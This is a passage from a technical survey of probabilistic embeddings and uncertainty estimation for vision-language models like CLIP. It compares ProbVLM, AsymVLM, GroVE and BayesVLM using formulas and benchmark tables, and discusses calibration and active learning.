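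### Adding a distribution to a frozen encoder

PCME, PCME++ and ProLIP all require training the encoders. Upadhyay and colleagues wanted distributions for models that already exist, and ProbVLM provides them with two small networks, or adapters, one for images and one for text. An adapter takes the frozen embedding z and passes it through three layers, with 256 units in between. It trains on a proxy dataset such as COCO and outputs a mean ẑ, a scale α and a shape β for each dimension. These are the parameters of a generalized Gaussian distribution, whose density is

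p(z) = β / (2α Γ(1/β)) · exp(−(|z − ẑ| / α)^β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The scale α sets the width. The shape β sets how quickly the tails fall: β = 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and β = 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails and so allows occasional large deviations.

Both of ProbVLM's losses are the negative logarithm of this density, without constants and summed over the dimensions. They differ in the target. The reconstruction loss uses the input's own frozen embedding:

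L_rec = (|ẑ − z| / α)^β − log(β/α) + log Γ(1/β)

The first term keeps the mean near z. A larger α reduces the penalty for any error in the mean but raises the second term, which penalizes extra width. With this loss alone, the adapter would learn to copy its input and shrink α towards zero.

The cross-modal loss prevents that by using the partner's frozen embedding as the target. For an image V and its caption T, it is

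L_cross = (|ẑᵥ − zₜ| / αᵥ)^βᵥ − log(βᵥ/αᵥ) + log Γ(1/βᵥ) + (|ẑₜ − zᵥ| / αₜ)^βₜ − log(βₜ/αₜ) + log Γ(1/βₜ)

The full loss is the sum of the two reconstruction losses and λ times L_cross, where the designer chooses λ. The exponent β made training unstable, so Upadhyay and colleagues recommend replacing the power with its linear approximation, 1 − β + β|ẑ − z|/α.

The mean can't sit on the image's embedding and the caption's embedding at once, so the width has to cover the gap. Take β = 1 and hold the mean fixed. If the average distance is r to the input's own embedding and c to its partner's, the total loss is lowest at α = (r + λc) / (1 + λ). Inputs with distant partners thus get wide distributions. The aleatoric score is the variance of the generalized Gaussian,

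σ² = α² Γ(3/β) / Γ(1/β)

which equals α²/2 for the bell curve and 2α² for the Laplace distribution. ProbVLM also computes an epistemic score by repeating the prediction with dropout switched on.

The calculation shows a problem with reading α as ambiguity, because c measures the distance from an input to its partners rather than the variation among those partners. Five captions clustered at some distance from an image produce the same α as five captions scattered around it at that distance, though only the scattered captions disagree. Part of the width can therefore come from a constant offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings.

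Even so, the score responds to missing information. When Upadhyay and colleagues masked more of an image or caption, the average uncertainty rose steadily. With a COCO-trained adapter on CLIP, the combined measure −SR² (ideally 1) was 0.93 for finding captions for COCO images, but only 0.10 for finding images for COCO captions, where vague queries should matter most. They also found that λ must not be zero, which fits the argument above, and that too large a λ makes the reconstruction worse.

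### Widths for text only

AsymVLM, by Ju and colleagues, differs from ProbVLM in two ways. It keeps its distributions on the surface of the sphere where all CLIP embeddings lie, whereas ProbVLM's extend through ordinary space. It also represents only texts as distributions, because Ju and colleagues think ProbVLM is mistaken to treat images and texts alike. The word "dog" applies to countless dogs, each of which people could photograph in countless ways, whereas a photograph shows one particular dog. An image can have many correct captions too, but in their view each caption covers a region of possible contents, and the image is a single point in all of those regions. They consider any remaining uncertainty about an image mainly epistemic, so broader training data would reduce it.

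This argument assumes that an image determines what it shows, which is reasonable for a clear photograph of a dog but much less so for a blurred or cropped one. ProLIP's results also give reason for caution, because its training produced the opposite asymmetry unless it was explicitly constrained not to.

AsymVLM describes each caption with the von Mises–Fisher distribution from Kirchhof and colleagues' proof. At an image embedding x, its density is

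p(x) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·x)

A three-layer adapter on top of the frozen text encoder outputs a vector whose direction is the mean direction μ and whose length is the concentration κ. A small κ indicates a vague caption. The image embeddings stay unchanged.

The loss is CLIP's contrastive loss with a different score for each pair. CLIP uses the cosine μ·x, and AsymVLM uses the logarithm of the density:

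κ μ·x + log C(κ)

C(κ) is hard to compute in hundreds of dimensions, so Ju and colleagues approximate its logarithm. They also tried the power spherical distribution, which has a similar shape and an exact formula, and got almost the same results.

The effect of κ depends on what the softmax compares. For one caption and many images, log C(κ) is the same for every image and cancels out. κ then multiplies the cosines as CLIP's multiplier t does, but with a separate value for each caption, and a low κ spreads the probability over many images. For one image and many captions, log C(κ) doesn't cancel. It falls as κ rises, so a specific caption with a high κ outscores a vaguer one only if its cosine with the image is high enough. Suppose that in 512 dimensions "a photo" has κ = 100, "a photo of a frog" has κ = 200, and both have the same cosine with an image, so CLIP would score them equally.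 With κ included, the frog prompt gets the higher score if that cosine is above about 0.27, and "a photo" gets it if the cosine is lower.

### Does the concentration help?

Ju and colleagues trained adapters on COCO, Flickr30k and CC-200k, a sample of 200,000 web images with captions, and tested each adapter on the dataset it was trained on. The table gives averages over five runs with CLIP's embeddings. The frozen model's recall comes from baselines that add a width to each embedding but leave its direction unchanged. The table labels the two retrieval directions as the paper's appendix does, because the headings in the paper's main table are swapped.

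| Task | Recall@1, frozen CLIP | Recall@1, ProbVLM | Recall@1, AsymVLM | Spearman, ProbVLM | Spearman, AsymVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, image to text | 50.0% | 48.0% | 56.1% | −0.981 | −0.988 |
| COCO, text to image | 30.4% | 29.3% | 39.2% | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| Flickr30k, image to text | 68.0% | 64.6% | 68.8% | −0.914 | −0.976 |
| Flickr30k, text to image | 45.1% | 42.2% | 50.4% | −0.985 | −0.995 |
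| CC-200k, image to text | 35.2% | 31.6% | 39.5% | −0.837 | −1.000 |
| CC-200k, text to image | 33.6% | 30.2% | 38.3% | −0.965 | −0.998 |

AsymVLM has the highest recall in every row, and its recall has an almost perfect negative correlation with its uncertainty. But the adapter also moves the caption directions, and it was trained to do so on captions from the dataset it was tested on. The comparison includes no adapter trained in the same way without κ, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in recall comes from modelling uncertainty.

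ProbVLM's rank correlations on COCO are already near −1, which leaves little room for improvement. A simpler baseline, adapted from the face recognition method Probabilistic Face Embeddings (PFE), learns only a Gaussian variance around each frozen embedding. It also does well on SigLIP's embeddings, where its correlations on the six tasks ranged from −0.947 to −1.000, compared with −0.967 to −1.000 for AsymVLM. The baseline was much less reliable with CLIP's embeddings. Its correlation on one CC-200k task was −0.521, with a standard deviation of 0.757 across runs. The advantage of AsymVLM's design therefore depends on the encoder.

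Ju and colleagues tested the design more directly with two sets of ablations on CC-200k. When they gave distributions to the images and points to the texts, recall no longer fell as uncertainty rose. When they gave distributions to both, recall fell slightly as uncertainty rose and was much worse overall. When they replaced the von Mises–Fisher distribution with a Gaussian, followed by normalisation, recall still fell almost linearly with uncertainty but was lower. For the uncertainty score, it seems to matter more that the distributions are on text rather than images than which distribution is used. The failure on images supports the claim that clear photographs have little ambiguity, but the result would be the same if images were ambiguous and this adapter had failed to learn it.

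Vague captions provide a test of uncertainty estimates that doesn't rely on retrieval errors. *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (2024) introduced the HierarCaps dataset, which gives each image four correct captions, from the most general to the most specific. The most specific is the original caption, and a language model generated the other three. One set starts with "water sports" and ends with a kite surfer in the air on a red board. HierarCaps has about 73,000 training items and 1,000 test items. AsymVLM assigned the most uncertainty to the most general captions and generally the least to the most detailed ones, and the density at the image's embedding rose as the captions became more detailed.

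General captions are also short, and Ju and colleagues found that uncertainty fell as the number of tokens grew. A score based only on word count would therefore pass much of this test. ProLIP offers some evidence that such models learn more than length, since Chun and colleagues found very long web captions with high uncertainty, including repeated phrases about invoice templates that describe almost nothing. On HierarCaps, ProLIP gave the more general of two neighbouring captions the wider distribution in 90.0% of cases, but its inclusion loss for masked inputs had trained it to do something similar. AsymVLM had no such loss term.

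The most practical result concerns images that fit none of the available classes. Ju and colleagues mixed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They used prompts naming the ten CIFAR-10 classes and one vague prompt for "none of the above".

| Method | CIFAR-10 images labelled correctly | CIFAR-100 images rejected |
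|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a vague prompt | 88.8% | 0.9% |
| CLIP fine-tuned without κ, vague prompt | 76.9–77.8% | 3.7–12.5% |
| AsymVLM with a vague prompt | 84.3–85.8% | 54.7–60.9% |
| Threshold on the top score, no vague prompt | 64.6% | 56.0% |
| Margin between the top scores, no vague prompt | 58.4% | 57.9% |

The ranges cover three vague prompts, such as "a photo" and "a photo of an object", and both of AsymVLM's distributions. CLIP almost never matched images to the vague prompt, because some class name nearly always had a higher cosine. In AsymVLM, log C(κ) gives the vague prompt an advantage when no specific prompt fits well. CLIP with a vague prompt is a weak baseline, so the threshold is the fairer comparison. The threshold rejected about as many CIFAR-100 images as AsymVLM did but lost far more correct labels. AsymVLM still accepted roughly four in ten of the images it should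 have rejected, and its rejection rate had a standard deviation of 9 to 15 percentage points across runs.

Adapting the text side also reduces accuracy on other tasks. After training on COCO, AsymVLM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 47%, compared with 64.2% for the original CLIP. Fine-tuning without κ lowered accuracy further, to 30.0%. A user who needs CLIP's general abilities can keep the original cosines for ranking and labelling and use κ only as an uncertainty score, but would lose the recall gains and this way of rejecting images.

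### A width from a Gaussian process

Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler (2025), in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models*, object that ProbVLM's networks output the parameters of a distribution without a statistical model of how the data arise. Their method, GroVE, uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process's predictions are precise near the training points and less precise further away.

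GroVE assigns every training pair one point x in a hidden space of only five dimensions, or ten for the bird and flower datasets. One Gaussian process maps x to the image's frozen embedding, and another maps the same x to the caption's. Both assume that nearby hidden points give similar outputs, with a similarity of

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is a learned length. Training adjusts the hidden points and both processes so that they reproduce the embeddings, and a second loss makes the distributions predicted for an image and its caption agree. Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pairs, so GroVE summarises the training data with 250 "inducing points".

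To find the hidden point for a new image or caption, GroVE starts from a random point and moves it until the Gaussian process reproduces the new embedding as well as possible. The uncertainty score is the predicted variance at that point, averaged over the embedding's dimensions. Venkataramanan and colleagues argue that an ambiguous input is compatible with a wider range of hidden points, which increases the variance.

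However, the variance of a Gaussian process also grows where training data are sparse. GroVE's learned noise is one number for all images and another for all texts, so it is the same for a vague caption and a precise one. A clear image far from the training pairs can get a wide distribution, which makes the score partly epistemic, although the paper presents it as a measure of ambiguity. The paper's active-learning experiment fits this reading. Fine-tuning CLIP on the bird images with the highest GroVE uncertainty helped more than fine-tuning on a random selection. If the score measured only ambiguity, we would have little reason to expect those images to be especially useful for training.

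The next table gives −SR² with CLIP's embeddings. The cosine baseline uses no adapter and takes the distance between the image and text embeddings as the uncertainty.

| Task | Cosine distance | ProbVLM | GroVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, image to text | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Flickr30k, text to image | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| COCO, image to text | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| COCO, text to image | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
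| CUB-200, image to text | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| CUB-200, text to image | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Flowers-102, image to text | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Flowers-102, text to image | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

GroVE is clearly better on birds and flowers, where the cosine gives no useful warning of errors. On everyday photographs, the cosine is competitive. It beats GroVE on one Flickr30k task here, and with BLIP, another VLM, it scored 0.80 against GroVE's 0.22 for finding images from COCO captions. Many comparisons in this literature omit the cosine baseline, but it takes no extra computation, and a new uncertainty method should have to beat it.

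Reported scores for ProbVLM also differ widely between papers. For finding images from COCO captions, Upadhyay and colleagues reported an −SR² of 0.10, Venkataramanan and colleagues obtained −0.01, and the correlation and R² in Ju and colleagues' paper imply about 0.98. All three groups used CLIP and trained on COCO. Differences in training and in how they grouped the queries can evidently move the score from about zero to nearly perfect, so a small lead for one method in one paper is weak evidence that the method is better.

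GroVE ranks candidates by a distance between distributions, and its Recall@1 for finding captions for COCO images was 51.2%, compared with 71.5% for plain CLIP in the same paper. But on the flower dataset, recall improved for both image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval. With 250 inducing points, GroVE took 392 milliseconds per example, compared with 33 for ProbVLM. It is also sensitive to the choice of similarity function. Switching to the rougher Matérn kernel reduced −SR² on one COCO task from 0.79 to 0.27.

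### Captions with two groups of matches

All of these methods give each input one centre and some width around it. This suits "a pet" badly because its matches form two groups, cats and dogs. Suppose for simplicity that all cat photographs lie in one direction and all dog photographs in another, at right angles to it. A von Mises–Fisher distribution that treats the two groups equally has its centre halfway between them, at a cosine of 0.71 to each, so its density is highest where there may be no photographs.

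The search results may not get much worse, since cats and dogs still tie and both still rank above cars. But the distribution no longer describes the ambiguity correctly, because "a pet" gets the same kind of wide distribution as a caption with one broad group of matches, such as "something outdoors". To ask the user "cat or dog?", a search program has to identify the two groups, and κ can only indicate that the query is vague. PCME and ProLIP are a little more flexible because they allow a different variance for each dimension, but their distributions also have only one peak.

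Chun and colleagues reply to this objection in the ProLIP paper. They compute the average squared distance between two mixtures of two Gaussians, where each mixture can have two peaks. A pair of single Gaussians with four times as many dimensions gives the same distance, up to a constant factor. They conclude that mixtures are unnecessary in a large enough space, and ProLIP's has 768 dimensions.

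The algebra is correct, but the result reflects the choice of distance more than the mixture. The average squared distance between two independent distributions depends only on their means and total variances, not on how many peaks they have. If half of the "pet" distribution lies exactly on the cats and half on the dogs, the average squared distance to a cat photograph is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. To an image halfway between the groups, it is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. An image in the empty middle therefore scores better than a real cat photograph, even though the mixture represents both groups perfectly.

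To benefit from two peaks, a model also needs a score that rewards closeness to either one. PCME's average match probability can do this, because one group of close draws is enough to raise it. Chun and colleagues also describe an older model, PVSE, that gives each input K points and trains only the best-matching pair among the K² combinations. It can place one point near the cats and one near the dogs, but the designer has to choose K in advance and the points have no probabilities. Nautiyal and colleagues instead learn the joint density of image and text embeddings without choosing its shape beforehand.

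### Inputs unlike the training data

The losses constrain the width only for inputs that resemble the training pairs. The adapter still outputs an α or κ for a very different embedding, but nothing in training makes the resulting width large or even sensible. The proof by Kirchhof and colleagues doesn't help here, because it covers only their own loss and inputs from the training distribution.

Venkataramanan and colleagues tested the adapters on datasets that the adapters had not been trained on. When retrieving bird images from captions, GroVE had a −SR² of 0.49 after training on birds and 0.04 after training on COCO. On the flower dataset, it scored 0.43 after training on flowers and 0.09 after training on COCO. ProbVLM, trained on COCO, scored 0.00 on birds and 0.01 on flowers, though Upadhyay and colleagues had reported 0.63 and 0.99 for the same transfers. Scores dropped less between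 similar datasets, and GroVE trained on COCO reached 0.74 when retrieving captions for Flickr30k images.

A better proxy dataset would help with this, but even correct widths would not show whether the frozen encoder has put an input in the wrong place. The sketch of a cat from the first section is not ambiguous, so its distribution should be narrow even if it is centered on the wrong point. A user who relies on the width would then get no warning of the error.

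An experiment with ProLIP comes close to this case. Chun and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images with an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to the pixels to cause errors. A single step of the attack cut zero-shot accuracy from 72.9% to 20.0%, but the average image variance rose only from 0.0147 to 0.0149. In a separate test, covering the central tenth of each image lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and raised the variance from 0.0148 to 0.0153. The variance therefore rose more when part of the image was hidden than when an attack made most of the predicted labels wrong.

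## Estimating ignorance from uncertainty about the model's weights

The width of a probabilistic embedding is a poor indicator of whether the encoder has put an input in the wrong place. One way to estimate that risk is to measure how far the embedding would move if training had produced slightly different weights. If all plausible weights put a photograph at nearly the same point, the training data determine where it belongs. If the point moves a lot, they don't, and the model's uncertainty about its position is epistemic.

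### Many weights fit the same data

Bayesian statistics gives "plausible weights" an exact meaning. Write θ for the weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule assigns every setting of the weights a probability:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(D | θ)

The prior p(θ) expresses which weights are plausible before training, and the likelihood p(D | θ) measures how well they fit the data. The product, rescaled so that it adds up to one, is the posterior. Ju and colleagues define the epistemic uncertainty of an input x as the total variance of its embedding z under the posterior:

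U(x) = Tr Cov(z)

The trace, Tr, adds up the variances in all the embedding's dimensions.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a model like CLIP, because rescaling it requires integrating over every possible setting of millions of weights. Practical methods use a few samples or an approximation instead.

*FUSE* (2026), a paper about uncertainty in VLMs, describes deep ensembles as averaging the predictions of independently trained networks. Repeating the training takes too much compute at CLIP's scale. Even after training, an ensemble of ten networks has to run every query through ten encoders and, for photograph search, store ten embeddings per photograph.

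Separately trained encoders do not share a coordinate system. Applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so two equally good training runs can place the same photograph at very different points and still produce the same matches. An ensemble of such encoders therefore has to compare cosine similarities or class probabilities rather than embeddings. The variance of the embeddings is informative only when all the sampled weights are close to one trained model.

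### Dropout in the encoder and in an adapter

Monte Carlo dropout gets its samples from a single network by using dropout at prediction time, when engineers normally turn it off. Each pass switches off different neurons, which gives a slightly different network. The program embeds the same image several times and uses the variance of the results as its epistemic score. *FUSE* credits Gal and Ghahramani (2016) with interpreting dropout at prediction time as approximate Bayesian inference. When Ju and colleagues used this method with a CLIP-style encoder, ten passes took 92.5 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 9.25 billion for one.

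ProbVLM avoids most of that cost by using dropout only in its small adapters. Upadhyay and colleagues trained the adapters with a dropout rate of 0.1. They run the frozen encoder once, pass its embedding through the adapter M times with dropout switched on, and take the variance of the predicted means:

σ²(epistemic) = (1/M) Σₘ (ẑₘ − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of the M means. They add this to the adapter's aleatoric variance to get the total. This is the counterpart of the entropy split for variances, since the total variance of a prediction is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means. With ten adapter passes, the whole calculation takes 10.35 billion operations.

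But the encoder's weights never change in this procedure, so the score reflects what the adapter has learned, which can differ a great deal from what the encoder has learned. Suppose the encoder wrongly places the sketch of a cat among photographs of foxes, and the adapter's proxy dataset contains many foxes. Every pass can then reproduce the embedding accurately, so the variance is low despite the encoder's error. Now suppose scanned letters are common in the encoder's training data but missing from the proxy dataset. The adapter was not trained on such embeddings, so its passes may disagree even though the encoder placed the letter well.

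Upadhyay and colleagues argue that the adapter's uncertainty is a good proxy for the encoder's, because the reconstruction loss keeps the adapter's mean close to the frozen embedding. Ju and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. They trained ProbVLM's adapters on several proxy datasets, kept the CLIP-style encoder fixed, and ran the selective classification test. Each table cell gives Acc@90%, then the Spearman correlation (ideally +1).

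| Test images | Dropout in the encoder | ProbVLM fitted on Conceptual Captions | ProbVLM fitted on LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.0%, 0.995 | 66.1%, 0.491 | 67.0%, 0.421 |
| Food101 | 87.7%, 0.891 | 88.7%, 0.998 | 83.6%, 0.467 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.4%, 0.968 | 78.0%, 0.816 | 77.4%, 0.321 |
| ObjectNet | 54.3%, 0.743 | 55.9%, 0.959 | 49.0%, −0.052 |
| ImageNet-R | 82.0%, 0.998 | 78.7%, 0.930 | 75.6%, 0.277 |
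| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.4%, 1.000 | 60.6%, 1.000 | 51.3%, 0.035 |

Switching the adapter's training data from Conceptual Captions to LAION lowered the correlation on all six benchmarks, even though the encoder and test images, and therefore the encoder's epistemic uncertainty, stayed the same. On ImageNet-Sketch, the correlation fell from 1.000 to 0.035, with a standard deviation of 0.871 over five runs, because the score ranked the drawings well in some runs and backwards in others.

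Dropout in the encoder needs no proxy dataset and did better on ImageNet, but it isn't reliable either. On a SigLIP model, its correlation was 0.94 for ImageNet-R but −0.77 for ImageNet, where rejecting more images tended to lower accuracy. The dropout rate, which an engineer chooses, also affects how far the embeddings spread, so their variance is only a rough guide to how tightly the training data constrain the weights.

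### BayesVLM's posterior over two matrices

Baumann and colleagues presented BayesVLM at ICLR 2026. It needs neither an adapter nor repeated passes, because it treats only the last layer of each encoder as uncertain. For an image, the frozen part of the encoder produces a feature vector φ, and a projection matrix P maps it to the unnormalised embedding g = Pφ. A second matrix, Q, does the same for text. BayesVLM estimates a posterior for P and Q.

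It does this with the Laplace approximation, which assumes that training has ended at a peak of the posterior. Near a peak, the logarithm of the posterior resembles an upside-down parabola, which is also the shape of a Gaussian's logarithm. A Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ* can therefore stand in for the posterior:

log p(θ | D) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The Hessian matrix H describes the loss's curvature in every direction, and the Gaussian's covariance is its inverse, H⁻¹. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because a small change in the weights would spoil the fit, and large in flat directions, where many settings fit about equally well. The prior adds a constant λ to the curvature in all directions and corresponds to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training.

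CLIP's loss doesn't fit this framework directly. A likelihood normally has a separate factor for each example, but in contrastive training the probability of each pair depends on the other images and texts in the batch. Baumann and colleagues therefore hold the text embeddings fixed when they estimate the curvature for P, so each image becomes an ordinary classification example whose classes are the captions. They hold the image embeddings fixed when they do the same for Q, and they treat P and Q as independent.

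They defend this approximation by pointing out that the Gaussian is still centred on weights that CLIP learned from images and texts together. They also estimated that the curvature linking P and Q is about 0.37 times as large as the curvature within each matrix. They call this moderate, but it isn't negligible, so the approximation leaves out some real dependence between P and Q.

The Hessian's size is another obstacle. A 512 × 512 projection has 262,144 weights, so its full Hessian would have about 69 billion entries. BayesVLM replaces it with the Kronecker product of two small matrices, H ≈ A ⊗ B, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of B:

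A = (1/√n) Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

B = (1/√n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀΛᵢJᵢ

The sums run over the n examples used for fitting. A measures how often and how strongly each feature direction occurs in them. B measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the embedding. Jᵢ converts a change in the embedding into changes in the match scores, and Λᵢ is the curvature of the softmax loss with respect to those scores. Together, the two factors have about half a million entries.

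Baumann and colleagues then add the prior to each factor, giving Ã = √τ A + √λ I and B̃ = √τ B + √λ I, where I is the identity matrix. The "pseudo-data count" τ compensates for fitting on a small sample of the training data. Because g is a linear function of P, it also has a Gaussian distribution:

g ~ N(Pφ, (φᵀÃ⁻¹φ) B̃⁻¹)

The matrix B̃⁻¹ is the same for every image. An image affects the covariance only through the number φᵀÃ⁻¹φ, so the uncertainty has the same shape for every image and varies only in size. The formula for texts has the same form.

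### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a feature vector has two entries, where the first responds to photographs and the second to drawings. Of 100 images used for fitting, 96 are photographs with features (1, 0) and 4 are drawings with features (0, 1). The matrix A then has 96/10 = 9.6 and 4/10 = 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With τ = 1 and √λ = 0.4, the diagonal entries of Ã are 10 and 0.8, and those of Ã⁻¹ are 0.1 and 1.25.

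The variance factor φᵀÃ⁻¹φ is therefore 0.1 for a new photograph and 1.25 for a new drawing. Fitting on one more drawing would lower the drawing's factor to about 1.11 and leave the photograph's at 0.10. The variance is large in directions that are rare in the fitting data and shrinks as more examples in those directions are added, as an epistemic score should.

To classify an image, the program needs the uncertainty of each cosine as well. Sampling thousands of random embeddings would be slow, so Baumann and colleagues derived a Gaussian approximation that they call ProbCosine. Let the image embedding have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² in dimension i, and the text embedding mean νᵢ and variance ωᵢ². The cosine then has approximately

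mean = Σ μᵢνᵢ / (ab)

variance = Σ [σᵢ²(νᵢ² + ωᵢ²) + μᵢ²ωᵢ²] / (a²b²)

where a² = Σ(μᵢ² + σᵢ²) and b² = Σ(νᵢ² + ωᵢ²). The class probabilities come from a softmax over

t · mean / √(1 + (π/8) t² · variance)

which reduces the score of a class when its cosine is uncertain.

To continue the example, suppose that P leaves the features unchanged, B̃⁻¹ is 0.1 in each dimension, and we ignore the uncertainty of the texts. The photograph's embedding then has a variance of 0.01 per dimension, and the drawing's has 0.125. Suppose also that each image has a cosine of 0.3 with the correct prompt and 0.1 with the only other prompt, and that t = 10. Plain CLIP gives the correct class a probability of 88% for both images. BayesVLM gives it 84% for the photograph and 69% for the drawing.

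ProbCosine replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. It also includes movement along the embedding's own direction, which normalisation would cancel. When the spread is small and equal in all directions, including this movement makes the variance too large by a factor of 1/(1 − c²), where c is the cosine, which is an error of only about 10% at c = 0.3. Baumann and colleagues compared the formula with 500 random samples for several image-text pairs and found that the two distributions looked similar.

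### Does BayesVLM improve confidence?

Baumann and colleagues estimated A and B from 327,680 image-text pairs in LAION-400M, less than 0.1% of the dataset. The encoders needed no further training, but the researchers used 1,097 labelled ImageNet images to choose τ.

The main measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a group has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The table gives ECE in percentage points for a CLIP-style model with a ViT-B-32 image encoder. Test-time augmentation, one of the comparison methods, combines the predictions for many altered copies of each image.

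| Test images | Plain CLIP | Temperature scaling | Test-time augmentation | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.59 | 5.51 | 9.63 | 4.22 |
| Food-101 | 3.91 | 4.74 | 4.18 | 1.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.31 | 3.07 | 5.27 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.20 | 4.80 | 2.88 | 1.78 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 11.52 | 3.61 | 11.75 | 3.57 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 8.71 | 2.67 | 9.92 | 2.06 |

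BayesVLM has the lowest error in every row, but its lead over temperature scaling varies. On UCF101, temperature scaling reduces the error from 11.52 to 3.61, practically the same as BayesVLM's 3.57 (3.77 elsewhere in the same paper). Food-101 and CIFAR-10 are better evidence for BayesVLM because temperature scaling made calibration worse there, evidently because one value of t, chosen on ImageNet, doesn't suit every dataset.

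BayesVLM's advantage is less clear in the average negative log-probability of the correct label. A method does better on this measure if it is less confident on the particular images it gets wrong. BayesVLM and temperature scaling differ by at most 0.06 on any of the seven datasets, and temperature scaling is slightly ahead on three. The difference would probably be larger if BayesVLM's image-specific variances were very good at identifying mistakes.

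BayesVLM's advantage in ECE also shrinks with other models. With the larger ViT-L-14 encoder, BayesVLM had the lowest ECE on four of the seven datasets, but on UCF101 its ECE was 5.37, compared with 3.40 for temperature scaling. With SigLIP, BayesVLM had the lowest ECE on only two datasets. Plain SigLIP was already well calibrated on several datasets, and BayesVLM raised its ECE on Food-101 from 1.66 to 3.49. SigLIP's training data are proprietary, so Baumann and colleagues had to fit the posterior on LAION-400M instead.

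A larger τ narrows the posterior and brings the predictions closer to plain CLIP's. When the researchers raised τ from 1 to 9, accuracy hardly changed, but the ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 2.58 to 5.29. They describe the method as robust to this setting, which is fair for accuracy but not for ECE. Like a temperature, τ sets the overall level of confidence, while the features determine how confidence differs between images.

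Better calibration doesn't show that the variance is epistemic, because a variance learned from ambiguity can also improve calibration. Baumann and colleagues also applied ProbCosine to PCME++, whose variances come from training on ambiguous image-text pairs. The ECE fell on all seven datasets, for example from 8.81 to 2.79 on Flowers-102. Ju and colleagues list BayesVLM as a method for aleatoric uncertainty only.

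BayesVLM's clearest practical advantage is that it slows CLIP down very little. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, it added 4.7% to the running time of a base-size CLIP model and 0.35% to that of a much larger one. Test-time augmentation needed almost 80 times as much computation as plain CLIP, but it raised accuracy on some datasets. On UCF101, it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 63.1%, while BayesVLM reached 61.4%.

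### Fitting the posterior on other data

Companies often keep their training data private, so a user may have to fit A and B on a proxy dataset. Baumann and colleagues simulated this by taking a model trained on LAION-400M and fitting its posterior on CC12M, another collection of web images with captions. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. ECE fell slightly on five of the seven datasets and barely changed on UCF101 (3.77 to 3.83), but rose from 2.06 to 3.89 on SUN397.

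This result is useful for users of closed models, though both datasets contain ordinary web images and probably share many features. In a harder test, the researchers distorted the LAION images before fitting, then evaluated the model on normal images. Removing all colour raised the ECE on Food-101 only from 1.69 to 2.62. Extreme JPEG compression raised it to 4.38 and the strongest blur to 11.52, compared with 3.91 for plain CLIP. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 81% throughout.

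A likely explanation is that the encoder produces different features for heavily blurred pictures, so a sharp photograph's features become rare in A and the photograph's variance increases. The posterior therefore measures how rare an image's features are in the fitting data, which may differ from how rare they were in CLIP's training data. BayesVLM shares this weakness with ProbVLM's adapter, although BayesVLM's posterior is still centred on CLIP's own trained weights.

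### Choosing examples to learn from

If a score measures ignorance, it should help identify useful training examples. Evaluators can test this directly with active learning, in which a program uses the score to choose a limited number of examples and the model trains on them. They then compare the resulting model with models trained on examples chosen in other ways.

The simplest informed way to choose an example to label is to pick the one with the highest entropy. But entropy is also high for ambiguous inputs, and labeling those may not improve the model much. Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) instead uses the mutual information, which is the epistemic part of the entropy. The mutual information is 0 for a purely ambiguous query such as "a pet".

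BALD measures what an example would reveal about the weights, whether or not that matters for the task. A very unusual image could reveal a lot about weights that have no effect on the images a user wants to classify. EPIG, or Expected Predictive Information Gain, measures the expected benefit for the target images instead:

EPIG(x) = E[ H(y* | x*) − H(y* | x*, x, y) ]

Here x* is a target image with unknown label y*, and x is the candidate example with label y. The average is over target images and the labels possible for x under the model. EPIG is high if learning the candidate's label would make predictions about the target images more certain.

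Baumann and colleagues built training pools that mixed several image styles and tested on a single style. One pool came from OfficeHome, which shows objects as art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. The other combined ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, with ImageNet-Sketch. They fine-tuned only the projection layers. With EPIG, they also updated P, A and B after choosing each example, so a second, nearly identical example would add less information.

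For BALD, they scored the unlabelled test images and then selected each high-scoring image's nearest neighbour in the labelled pool. They also tried this "targeted" selection with entropy and with random choice. The targeted baselines are the fairer comparison, because selecting examples near the test images can help whichever score is used.

BALD and EPIG beat untargeted random and entropy selection across the target styles and numbers of examples. The results were closer against targeted entropy. Accuracy was about the same on OfficeHome's product pictures and on ImageNet-Sketch, although EPIG consistently gave the correct labels a higher average probability. Using the weight posterior therefore seems to improve on entropy alone, but in some cases it improves confidence rather than accuracy.

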